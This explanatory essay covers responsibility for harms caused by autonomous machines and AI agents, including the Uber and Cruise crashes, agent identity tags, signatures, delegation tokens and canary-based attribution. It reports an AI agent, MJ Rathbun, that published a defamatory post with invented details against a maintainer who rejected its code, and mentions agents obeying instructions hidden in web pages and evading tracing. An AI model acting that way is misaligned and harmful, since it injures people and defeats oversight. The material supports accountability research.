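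2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells users what the machine will do, so they answer for the results when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't. If a properly used candle burns down a house, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do.
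4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it has better information than they do, reacts faster, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be justly held responsible for them. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. It also could not have prevented all such errors, because the lift learns by making them.

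The Tempe crash fits the argument less well than it first appears to, because the third premise concerns machines that rewrite their own rules in use. All of Uber's Volvos ran the same software, and the faults the NTSB traced most fully lay in fixed rules about lanes, labels and braking. Matthias himself holds programmers responsible for rules they write line by line.

The fourth premise is more interesting because a supervisor was present, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive one would have had two to four seconds to respond. She nominally had the control that Matthias requires. But Uber had her work alone, for hours at a time, on a task that people are known to perform badly. She bears some blame because she chose to watch a television show. Still, a company that seats someone at the wheel can seem to close a responsibility gap when it has only decided in advance who will be blamed.

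### The decision to deploy

In *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2014), Johnson and Noorman concede that people will not fully predict or directly control such machines. They argue that humans remain responsible, because people still decide how reliable an agent must be and under what conditions it may operate. Recommendations that Technology and Society published in 2017 attribute any gap in responsibility to "human decisions to deploy technologies without knowing how they will behave".

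Matthias had partly anticipated this. In a footnote, he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he calls that "a different point" and adds that no safer system may have been available. Johnson and Noorman's argument works only if responsibility for releasing an unpredictable machine extends to the harm it later does, and Matthias treats the two as separate.

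On this crash, Johnson and Noorman have the better case. Uber's staff decided to disable the Volvo's collision-warning and automatic braking system, to delay emergency braking by their own software, to remove the second person from the car and to test at 45 mph. Each decision made it more likely that the car would kill a pedestrian it failed to recognise, and hitting a pedestrian is the most obvious danger of testing cars in a city. Safer ways of testing were also available, since Uber adopted several within nine months. Their reply would be weaker if a machine caused a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Somebody would still have decided to release the machine, but it would be less clear what they had done wrong. The reply also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the people who made the different decisions.

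Other critics reject Matthias's first premise. According to Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), Santoro and colleagues point out that societies already hold people responsible for outcomes beyond their control. Under strict liability, for example, a party must pay even without being at fault. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that engineers have a professional duty to answer for dangerous products. Either approach would give the victim's family someone to hold responsible. But strict liability does not require a diagnosis, so it would not have revealed that the software was discarding the woman's earlier positions.

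### Explaining behaviour afterwards

Matthias argues that if nobody can predict a machine's behaviour, nobody controls it. The Tempe investigation shows that investigators can still explain behaviour that nobody could predict. Mamdani and Pitt argued that some agents have too many internal states for anyone to guarantee their future behaviour. But an investigator only has to follow the one sequence of states that occurred, and can do so if the agent recorded it.

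Several features of the case made this possible. Nobody had to trace the car's owner, and Uber had written the driving software, put the car on the road and kept the main log. The software was also divided into stages that passed readable results to one another, such as "bicycle" or "static". Investigators could see that the predicted path had changed when a label did, and then learn from Uber which rule connected the two.

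The diagnosis is weakest on object classification. The NTSB established when the labels changed, but it gives little explanation of why the same lidar produced "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds and "bicycle" at 2.6. It attributes the missing pedestrian label to the absence of a crosswalk in one passage, and in another says only that identifying objects is challenging for any such system. Uber could make the car safer without a full explanation, because once the software kept an object's earlier positions, a change of label mattered much less.

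Matthias made a similar distinction between types of software. A symbolic system stores its knowledge as explicit facts and rules, which people can inspect and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned across a large table of numerical weights, so people have to infer what it knows by giving it test inputs and observing the results.

Suppose a single network had driven the car, turning camera images into steering and braking commands. Even if its log contained every image and command, an investigator could not read the steps between them. The investigator could replay the last six seconds with changes, such as removing the bicycle, adding a crosswalk or turning night into day, and see when the car braked. That might establish that the network fails to respond to people pushing bicycles in the dark. But engineers would have no rule to rewrite, so the company would have to retrain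 the network and then test it for new faults. Diagnosis would still be possible, but it would depend on experiments after the crash and would probably be less certain.

### What Cruise showed its regulators

The Tempe investigators benefited from one company holding the main log, but that arrangement works only if the company shares what it has. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car, and fled. The driverless car, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran her over and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

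Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from two reports commissioned by Cruise. Almost five seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, its software had predicted paths for her and the other vehicle that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. It lost steady track of her after the first impact, then misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, so it began the pull-over manoeuvre. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of its cameras the whole time. The car stopped only because its wheels were slipping, and might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The engineers Cruise hired identified no hardware or software failure, which suggests that the system worked as designed in a situation the design did not cover. Cruise staff called the expectation that the car should have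 tracked her an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

The recordings left little doubt about the dragging. Cruise's remote-assistance contractors connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving. By 3:45 the next morning, a message among the company's crisis team stated plainly that the car had driven forward with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 people at Cruise, including its chief executive, knew by the time it briefed regulators and journalists. What each audience learned from Cruise on 3 October varied a great deal:

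| Audience | What Cruise provided |
|---|---|
| San Francisco transport, fire and police officials | The full video, with discussion of the dragging |
| The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in a video call | A spoken summary that left out the dragging, and a video that failed to play that part |
| NHTSA, in writing | A crash report that left out the dragging and, separately, a copy of the full video |
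| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | A briefing that, according to the department, did not disclose the dragging |
| Journalists | A video that ended at the moment of impact |

A tamper-proof log would not have prevented this, because Cruise left the recording intact but did not point out its most important seconds. NHTSA had the complete video the day after the crash, yet Cruise left the dragging out of its ten-day report too, and included it only in the thirty-day report of 2 November. By then California had suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise acknowledged that its failure to disclose the dragging was part of the reason.

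In September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In November, the company admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Under the three-year agreement described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise must pay a $500,000 fine, run a safety compliance programme and report annually to prosecutors, who may revive the case if it breaks the agreement.

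Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise had hired to review its conduct, had reached a milder conclusion that January. It found that the evidence so far did not establish that staff had intentionally misled regulators (quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and its parent, General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'. The engineering report is also limited, because Cruise published it with heavy redactions that remove even the direction in which the pedestrian was moving when the first car hit her. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present the company as favourably as possible.

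## Identity tags for individual AI agents: designs, standards and use

Investigators in Tempe and San Francisco knew from the start whose car had hit the pedestrian. But the operator of a website that receives ten thousand malformed requests from a software agent may know only the internet address they came from, which may belong to a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of customers. Designers of identity tags want each request to include information that identifies whose agent sent it.

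### Why the tag belongs to an instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching the tag to an instance, which it defines roughly as one user together with one history of interaction. For example, each new chat a person opens with ChatGPT is a separate instance.

The tag identifies an individual instance rather than the model because copies of the same model can behave very differently. One user may give a copy harmful instructions, an attacker may hijack another, and a third may malfunction. If the furniture shop's payment firm could recognise only the model, it would have to block every business that used the model to stop one faulty returns agent.

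Existing identifiers are not enough to identify individual agents. An API token, the code a program presents to an online service, usually identifies a user or device, and only to that service. A user account shows which person an agent belongs to, but not which of that person's agents it is.

The simplest tag in the proposal has two parts, a number for the system and a number for the instance. Chan and colleagues then work out when an agent should get a new one:

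| Event | Effect on the tag |
|---|---|
| The user opens a new chat | New instance number |
| The user reloads a saved session | Same number, because its earlier incidents may still be relevant |
| The user regenerates an answer and continues both versions | A separate number for each version, linked to the original |
| The deployer's software combines several instances into one agent | New number, linked to those of the parts |
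| The user fine-tunes the model, training it further on new data | New system number, linked to the old one |

A deployer can apply these rules only to events it can detect. If a user pastes an old conversation into a new chat, the new chat gets a new number with no link to the old one. The deployer could look for this copying by comparing everything its users type, but Chan and colleagues think such an invasive check may be appropriate only when the stakes are high.

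### What the tag carries and who would want it

The number is useful because it links to other information about the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with three items: the system card (the developer's published account of how it tested the model and what it found), a database of incidents involving the system, and the tags of any agents that created this one or that it created. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls such a collection an "agent card", which could also list the agent's goals, the tools it can use and the people or companies behind it.

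*Visibility into AI Agents* leaves three choices open for each use: which outputs carry a tag, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or shows only that some agent was involved. A request to a bank can easily include a tag in its header, but users can often strip a watermark from an image. A tag may be necessary for a purchase but not for a web search.

Different readers may also need different parts of the same tag. A police force investigating fraud might learn the user's name, while an online shop would learn only that a known company runs the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods for revealing one fact without the rest, so that a shop could confirm, without reading an agent's instructions, that they contain no known attack. A recipient could still pass on what it has learned.

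Chan and colleagues use a telephone scam to illustrate the links between agents. A user tells an agent to defraud people by phone, and the agent creates sub-agents through several deployers to make the calls. The phone company stores each sub-agent's tag with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, and its deployer identifies the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the callers through their internet addresses anyway, so in this case tags might only save time. Tracing by tag also fails if the phone company accepts callers without tags.

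Deployers have little incentive to adopt tags, since they would bear the cost while phone companies, banks and the public got most of the benefit. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could require tags for large financial transactions, and that online services could limit how many requests an untagged agent may send. They point to HTTPS, the encrypted web connection, which became normal without a central enforcer because browsers and search engines favoured sites that used it. The comparison is a little optimistic, because HTTPS protected a website's own customers, whereas a tag makes an agent's user easier to trace. Users will probably accept tags only in exchange for access to services they want.

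Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, starting with agents that move money or contact people, and they want untagged agents to keep some access.

### How a signature makes a tag hard to forge

An attacker could alter a genuine tag on its way to the recipient, invent a tag and attribute it to a trusted company, or attach a genuine tag to a different agent. Ordinary encryption of the connection deals with alteration. The other two attacks require a digital signature. In the furniture shop's case it could work as follows:

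1. The software company that runs the returns agent generates two mathematically related keys. It keeps the private key secret.
2. It publishes the other, the public key, in a directory at a fixed address on its own website, so anyone who knows the website can connect the key to the company.
3. When the agent requests a refund, the company's software condenses the request into a short number called a digest. The request includes the tag, the amount, the payee, an expiry time and a number that the company will never reuse. The software combines the digest with the private key to make a signature.
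4. The payment firm fetches the public key from the directory and uses it to check the signature against the request it received.
5. If someone steals the private key, the company withdraws the public key from the directory, and firms that check the directory again will reject anything signed with the stolen key.

A toy version of RSA, a standard signature method, shows why the check works. Suppose the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the digest of the request is 4. The company raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33 to get a remainder of 16, which is the signature. The payment firm raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33 to get a remainder of 4, which matches the digest. If a thief had changed the payee so that the digest became 5, the signature would still yield 4 and the firm would refuse the request. To forge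 a new signature, the thief would need the private key, which can be worked out by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Factoring is easy for 33 but impractical for the numbers of more than 600 digits that real systems use.

The expiry time and the single-use number protect against a thief who copies a whole signed request and sends it again. Withdrawing a public key is less reliable, because a firm that has stored it may keep accepting it until its next check. Credentials that expire within minutes reduce this problem.

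If all forty copies of the returns agent share the company's key, the signature proves only that the company sent the request. The payment firm has to trust the company to have put the right instance number in the request. The company could instead give each copy its own key and a company-signed certificate, and then cut off one copy without stopping the other thirty-nine.

Many agents have no such protection. *Back to the Future* (2026), a post by engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that developers often give agents permanent API keys or "bearer tokens", which work for anyone who holds them. Developers often leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files and even logs, so a diagnostic log can leak the credential meant to identify the agent.

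A valid signature also identifies only the agent that sent a request, not who was directing the agent. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agent's software will sign the resulting request as usual, and the payment firm will not know that somebody else was directing the agent.

### From a clerk to a sub-agent

The signature leads to a company, but an investigator may also need to know who gave the agent its task. Suppose a clerk at the shop tells the returns agent to clear Monday's returns, and the agent starts a sub-agent for each refund. OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app access to an account without sharing their password, has an extension that records who delegated a task. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, on the security blog Darinor (2026), explains that the extension dates from 2020 and identifies both the person who delegated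 the task and the agent acting for that person in one token. The token can also list earlier agents in the chain.

The clerk signs in and approves the task. The shop's login service issues a token that names the clerk as the person and the returns agent, agent 17, as the actor. It allows refunds of up to £200 until midnight. Agent 17 exchanges this token for a narrower one for its sub-agent, 17-3. The new token still names the clerk, but it lists 17-3 as the current actor and 17 as the previous one, and allows a single refund of up to £90 on order 4417. The sub-agent sends the new token to the payment firm, which stores a copy.

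The payment firm's record would look different if the agents had borrowed the clerk's login or shared one account for the whole shop:

| | Delegated token | Clerk's own login | Shared shop account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person named | The clerk | The clerk | Nobody |
| Agent named | Sub-agent 17-3 | None | None |
| Agent that created it | Returns agent 17 | None | None |
| What it may do | One refund, up to £90 | Anything the clerk may do | Anything the account may do |

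Once agent 17 signs in with the shared account, its requests no longer include a link to the clerk. Every later request shows the same account, whether it came from an agent, a sub-agent or the shop's manager. The shop might still find the clerk by matching times in its own logs, but the payment firm could not.

If the agents use the clerk's own login, the record names a person but hides the agents, so the clerk appears to have made the refund herself. Darinor describes a malicious web page that tricks an agent into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m., which every log would record as a legitimate export by an employee. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials, and calls the result an accountability gap. An identity group at the World Wide Web Consortium dealt with the problem on its own mailing list by banning all non-human agents, so that it could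 attribute every message to an individual, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026).

Delegated tokens also have weaknesses. Under the OAuth extension, a service decides whether to grant access based on the person and the current actor, and earlier agents in the chain are listed for information only. The payment firm could therefore accept sub-agent 17-3 without checking whether agent 17 had the right to create it. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing tokens suit a single organisation and few handovers, while agents increasingly pass tasks to other companies' agents.

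The clerk's approval may also not show that she read the request. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests from their agents click "allow" without reading them. If a clerk approves sixty refunds that way, all of them, including the one that went to a stranger, carry her signed approval.

### Work on standards in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has several groups working on these problems, with many proposals to consider. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), a guide by a digital identity consultant, notes that two independent designs for agent authorisation are both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, a separate body. Flanagan's *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*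 (2026) cautions that discussion of a proposal in an IETF group does not mean the group has accepted it as a standard.

A third effort builds on identifiers for "workloads", the IETF's term for running pieces of software. The IETF's draft *AI-Auth* (February 2026) requires every agent to have a unique identifier that remains stable for as long as the workload's identity lasts. According to the IETF's meeting notes, by July the responsible group was revising a specification for credentials that bind a key to a workload and hoped to finish before its November meeting.

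Chan and colleagues asked in 2024 whether to identify the software or the instance, and the question still causes confusion. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants in a joint session at the November meeting in San Francisco discussed how loosely OAuth has treated this distinction. She suggests that what a service needs to know about a sub-agent depends on the service's purpose. A website defending itself against overload, for example, may not need an identity.

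Another proposal at that meeting would connect tags to logs. In May, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF to consider a new working group in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. Existing logs and authorisation systems each record part of what an agent does, but they have no common way to link a user's intent, the chain of delegation, the permissions in force and the resulting actions across several companies. An investigator may therefore be unable to establish who started an action or how an agent's permissions changed. Under the accompanying draft, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), each system would produce records in a common format and pass along a reference that links them. In the furniture shop's case, an engineer could use that reference to match the payment firm's record of a refund to the data company's record of the look-up.

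The IETF declined the request in July but held a session called AUDIT in November. Most of its agenda was for discussing the proposed group's scope and charter, and presentations of draft solutions were not allowed. Work on common audit records for agents is therefore at a very early stage.

NIST has concentrated on agents inside organisations. In February it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asking the public how to identify agents, withdraw their keys, link their actions to a person's authorisation and protect their logs from tampering. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. By August NIST's engineers had concluded that every agent needs its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the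 user or system that operates it. They plan to publish further guidance and demonstrate designs with commercial products.

Booth and colleagues exclude external agents from untrusted sources from their initial work, though they may cover public-facing agents later. The choice is practical, because a company can issue tags to its own agents and inspect its own systems. But it leaves out the case where a tag matters most, when a stranger's agent visits a website and causes harm. NIST's engineers acknowledge that businesses have little control over the identity of their customers' agents, and may be unable to tell an agent from a person if the customer has shared a password with it.

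China has moved furthest towards a national scheme. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued a guideline on agents, according to *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (Tang, 2026) in the official *Science and Technology Daily*. The guideline discusses research into registration platforms and digital identities for agents, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. In June the *South China Morning Post* described the country's first national standard for connecting agents, which would give them "digital ID cards" (Cao, 2026). In July the Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported that the standard consists of seven documents covering an agent's whole life cycle (*给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* ["Issuing ID cards to AI"], 2026). These are guidance documents, so companies don't have to follow them.

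### How many agents carry a tag

Few published counts exist of how many agents identify themselves. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic survey that Staufer and colleagues released in early 2026, examined thirty prominent agents. Most had no documented practice of telling outsiders that they were AI, and several imitated human browsing. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, by contrast, cryptographically signed its requests to websites. The index counts products, so it doesn't measure what share of agent traffic is signed, and more companies may have adopted signing since.

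China has a separate national "digital ID" system for humanoid robots, which assigns each machine a code covering its development, production, maintenance and recycling. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported in May that more than 100 companies had joined and had issued codes to over 28,000 robots of 200 models. These figures don't show whether anyone has used a code to establish responsibility for an accident.

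### Remote ID for drones

Of the identity tags that laws already require on a large scale, the one for drones is the closest to a tag for AI agents. Under the US Remote ID rule, most drones that must be registered have to broadcast an identifying number throughout each flight, along with the time and the drone's position, altitude and speed. Drones with built-in equipment also broadcast the operator's position, while those with an add-on module broadcast the take-off point instead. Recreational drones weighing less than 250 grams are exempt, and owners may fly untagged drones in a few designated areas. Pilots had to comply from September 2023, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held off enforcing the rule against them until March 2024, partly because add-on modules were scarce.

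Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the broadcast, but it doesn't contain the owner's name. The FAA keeps the register that links the number to a person and shares that information with police for authorised purposes. Chan and colleagues propose similar selective disclosure for agents.

In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the state, local and tribal police forces it interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was developing a more direct way for police to look up owners, but had no plan or timetable for releasing it. Many police officers therefore could not identify a drone's owner from the tag it broadcast. Agent tags could fail in the same way if a payment firm stored a valid signature but had nobody to contact when the agent misbehaved.

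The rule requires drones to carry tamper-resistant equipment but doesn't require them to sign their broadcasts cryptographically. Someone with a cheap radio can therefore transmit the number of a drone that isn't there. Signed agent tags would be much harder to fake. But an untagged agent may look like any other visitor to a website, while a police officer can see a drone that broadcasts nothing.

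### Evasion and false accusations

A signature doesn't stop a user from lending a tagged agent to someone else, or using it to buy something for a person the seller would refuse. It also doesn't help once a thief has the private key. Chan and colleagues worry that people who rely too heavily on tags may accuse an innocent user who lacks the expertise to show what went wrong. They advise investigators not to treat a tag as conclusive evidence, and want everyone who can read a tag to learn when someone has compromised it.

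A more serious objection is that the people most likely to cause harm won't use tags. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the tag off. *Visibility into AI Agents* argues that an agent still needs other people's services to accomplish much. Banks, phone companies and cloud providers could refuse untagged agents or slow them down, and cloud providers could ask customers who run very large numbers of agents to show that they have tagged them. Courts could also consider whether a user adopted tags when deciding liability for harm.

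This reply is strongest for services that already check their customers' identities, such as banks, and weaker for the open web, where an agent can operate a browser as a person would. Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, tests meant to tell people from programs, but Chan and colleagues expected advances in AI to make them ineffective. Tags will probably work best for finding the owners of honest agents that malfunction, while investigators will often have to trace hostile agents without them.

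### Surveillance and control

Borking and colleagues warned in 1999 that a readable tag exposes an agent's user, and agents now handle far more of people's lives. Flanagan compares visiting several airline websites with telling an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets the user to a job interview without their employer's knowledge. If the agent carried the same tag everywhere, companies could combine what each had seen. AUDIT's proponents want investigators to have links between intent, delegation and action, but those links would also be valuable to advertisers and governments.

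A new number for each task would prevent websites from linking a user's activities through the tag alone. The US drone rule similarly lets pilots use a temporary session number instead of the drone's serial number. However, somebody must keep a list connecting the numbers to people, or nobody can use the tags to establish who is responsible. Chan and colleagues point out that hackers could steal a deployer's list and that governments could demand it. The deployer could protect users by deleting entries after a fixed period, but investigators then couldn't trace a tag to a person if the harm took longer to emerge.

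In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a US federal appeals court rejected a privacy objection to the Remote ID rule for drones, reasoning that pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their location while they fly a drone in the open. That reasoning would be much harder to apply to an agent that manages its user's medical appointments.

Tag issuers also gain power over who may use an agent. If banks and shops accepted only agents from a few certified companies, users would have to choose one of them, even if those companies kept excessive logs or did not support the user's language. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests voluntary standards, free software for adding tags, and requirements limited to risky services. Both papers cite as a model Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free certificates to websites.

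Let's Encrypt can serve everyone cheaply because it checks only that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is. An equally open issuer of agent tags would limit the power of large companies, but an injured person might be able to trace a tag only to an anonymous website. An issuer that verified people's identities would offer more accountability, but it would also have more information about them and more power to exclude them. Chan and colleagues' proposal to limit tags to uses such as large payments is a sensible compromise, because banks already have to identify their customers.

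### Why a tag doesn't explain what happened

Even a perfect tag identifies only who or what was involved. All forty copies of the returns agent had the same model, system card and instructions, yet only one paid a stranger. It did so because of what it read in the merged order books, and only a log could show what that was.

Information attached to a tag can narrow the search for a cause. If twenty shops reported misdirected refunds and all the tags listed the same software version, engineers would have good reason to examine that version. But a list of an agent's tools and past incidents only describes what it could do and what similar agents have done. The list may also be out of date. Chan and colleagues found that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, so an accurate link could have led an investigator to a description of an older model.

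*Visibility into AI Agents* therefore treats activity logs as a separate measure for tracing the source and cause of a harm.

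## Tracing an agent that carries no tag

In February 2026 an AI agent with the username MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing graphs, after he declined a code change it had submitted. Shambaugh (2026) explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires every contribution to involve a person who understands the new code. The agent then looked up his earlier work and personal information, and posted about 1,100 words on its own blog accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It presented some invented details as fact.

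Anyone could see which account had published the post, but nothing connected the account to a person. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no company could shut it down. Shambaugh thought it was impossible in practice to find out whose computer it was running on. He asked whoever had deployed the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred.

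### What the public traces revealed

After a reader showed him how, Shambaugh collected the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share code. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was running autonomously. The pattern doesn't rule out that someone had told the agent to retaliate, which would have taken only one message. He also plotted the activity by time of day, but much of it was replies to other people, so the plot mostly showed when American users were awake.

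The agent's own statements were no more useful. In one comment, it wrote both that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself.

Investigators can learn more from public traces when they can compare them with earlier activity from a known owner. Shambaugh had no such activity to use. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) linked at least some activity on a web security service to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reported that researchers had connected the company's agents to at least twelve more websites.

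He also had to guard against false claims, so he asked anyone who claimed the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the account, but not who they were.

About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and apologised "if" it had harmed Shambaugh, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator claimed to have sent mostly very short messages, such as "respond how you want", and denied ordering the attack or reading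 it before it appeared.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account became inactive. He had found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. The agent stopped because its operator chose to respond, and nobody had to take responsibility for the harm under their own name.

### What the configuration explained

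The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, the plain-English configuration file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when right. It contained no request to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Shambaugh could easily see how an agent with these instructions would write such a post.

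His explanation is plausible, but the file also includes the line "Don't be an asshole". Someone who read it in January could not have known which instruction the agent would follow when a maintainer declined its code. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, so the file alone doesn't explain why this refusal led to an attack.

The file's history is also missing. OpenClaw lets an agent rewrite its own SOUL.md, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared or changed. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read like AI writing. The mistake was a careless instruction if the operator wrote the combative lines, or letting the agent edit its instructions unsupervised if the agent added them. A dated record of each change would have shown which happened.

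The agent had separately posted a copy of the file that matched the operator's except for several missing lines at the end. The match is a weak check because the operator could also post to the agent's blog. Shambaugh had no logs of the agent's activity beyond GitHub, so he could only estimate probabilities. He gave a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a person wrote it while posing as an AI.

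### Marking what an agent reads

The companies whose models the operator used probably held some of the missing evidence. An agent's software may run on a private computer, but if it relies on a hosted model, the vendor receives every request to that model and records it against an account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) proposes a way to find that account without the operator's help, whereas a signed tag works only if someone has attached it.

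Agent attribution is the task of finding the operator who deployed an AI agent, starting from something the agent has been seen to do. This is difficult because the victim sees the agent's actions and the model vendor sees its requests and account, but neither sees both sides. Investigators can already link the two through platform records, payments and court orders, but each case requires a separate inquiry across several organisations. For example, the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was attributed only when two companies connected their investigations.

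Watermarks, which developers hide in a model's output, can at best show which model wrote a text. Many accounts may share that model, so a watermark isn't enough to trace an untagged agent.

The proposed method instead puts a signal into what the agent reads. Chocron and colleagues call the signal a canary. If GitHub's abuse team had wanted to trace MJ Rathbun, it could have worked like this:

1. The team replies to the agent on GitHub and includes an invented reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19.
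2. It records when the agent reads the reply, say 14:03, and allows a minute on either side for delays and differences between clocks.
3. It sends the code and the two-minute window to every participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches the inputs of all sessions active in that window and produces a ranked list of matches.
5. The vendor's staff review the list. They can warn or suspend the account, or identify its holder to the authorities through legal process.

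The vendor doesn't show the team any unrelated sessions, and ordinary users don't have to register their agents. The method would have had a fair chance of working on MJ Rathbun, which routinely checked GitHub for mentions of itself. Switching providers would not have protected the operator if the vendor in use at 14:03 took part.

When an agent can't be contacted on demand, an investigator has to leave signals where it is likely to go next, such as on the next server in a sequence it is working through. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the signal and the search fails.

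An exact code also has to reach the model intact. Speech recognition may transcribe it wrongly, and some agents summarise a web page before the main model reads it, which may remove the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested "semantic canaries", features of meaning or style such as an angry caller or a page that reads like a charity's website. A single feature is too common to identify anybody, so the investigator secretly draws several from a long list, works them all into the text, and asks the vendor for sessions that contain most of them.

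### How often the search found the right session

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- **Conversations.** A language model generated 200,000 twelve-turn conversations. The signals came from a list of 30 habits of writing.
- **Web pages.** The team marked pages from a sample of 10,000 in a public web archive, using a list of 28 features such as the type of site, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages.
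- **Hacking exercises.** An agent tried to break into fifteen test websites built for the study. The team used the same 28 features and kept 150 unmarked sessions for comparison.

Exact codes worked almost perfectly when nobody interfered. The vendor's search recovered every code planted in the conversations and the hacking exercises. On web pages, the best-placed visible codes reached the model more than 60 percent of the time when another model extracted the page's content first.

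The results for semantic signals varied more. In each row below, the investigator planted five signals:

| Setting | Signals needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions matched by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
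| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In "targeted rewriting", a model that had the full list of possible signals, but not the secret selection, rewrote the text before it reached the agent's model. Signals in web pages survived well because the pages repeat their purpose in menus, headings and body text. Conversations have fewer places where a signal can survive.

According to the paper's abstract, the protocol "withstands adaptive transformations", which is fair for web pages but too strong for conversations with five signals. With nine signals, the vendor still found 84.7 percent of rewritten conversations in one test. The rewriting also removed 28 percent of the names and 27 percent of the numbers, which would hamper an agent trying to run a scam. In the hacking exercises, rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39 to 17 percent when the pages carried six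 signals. The team measured this damage with more signals than in the table, so it isn't clear how much an operator would lose by achieving the table's reductions.

The figures for web pages and hacking exercises may overstate the detector's accuracy, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave it more data to analyze. The false-match rate for hacking exercises is also imprecise, since a single session out of 150 changes it by about 0.7 percentage points.

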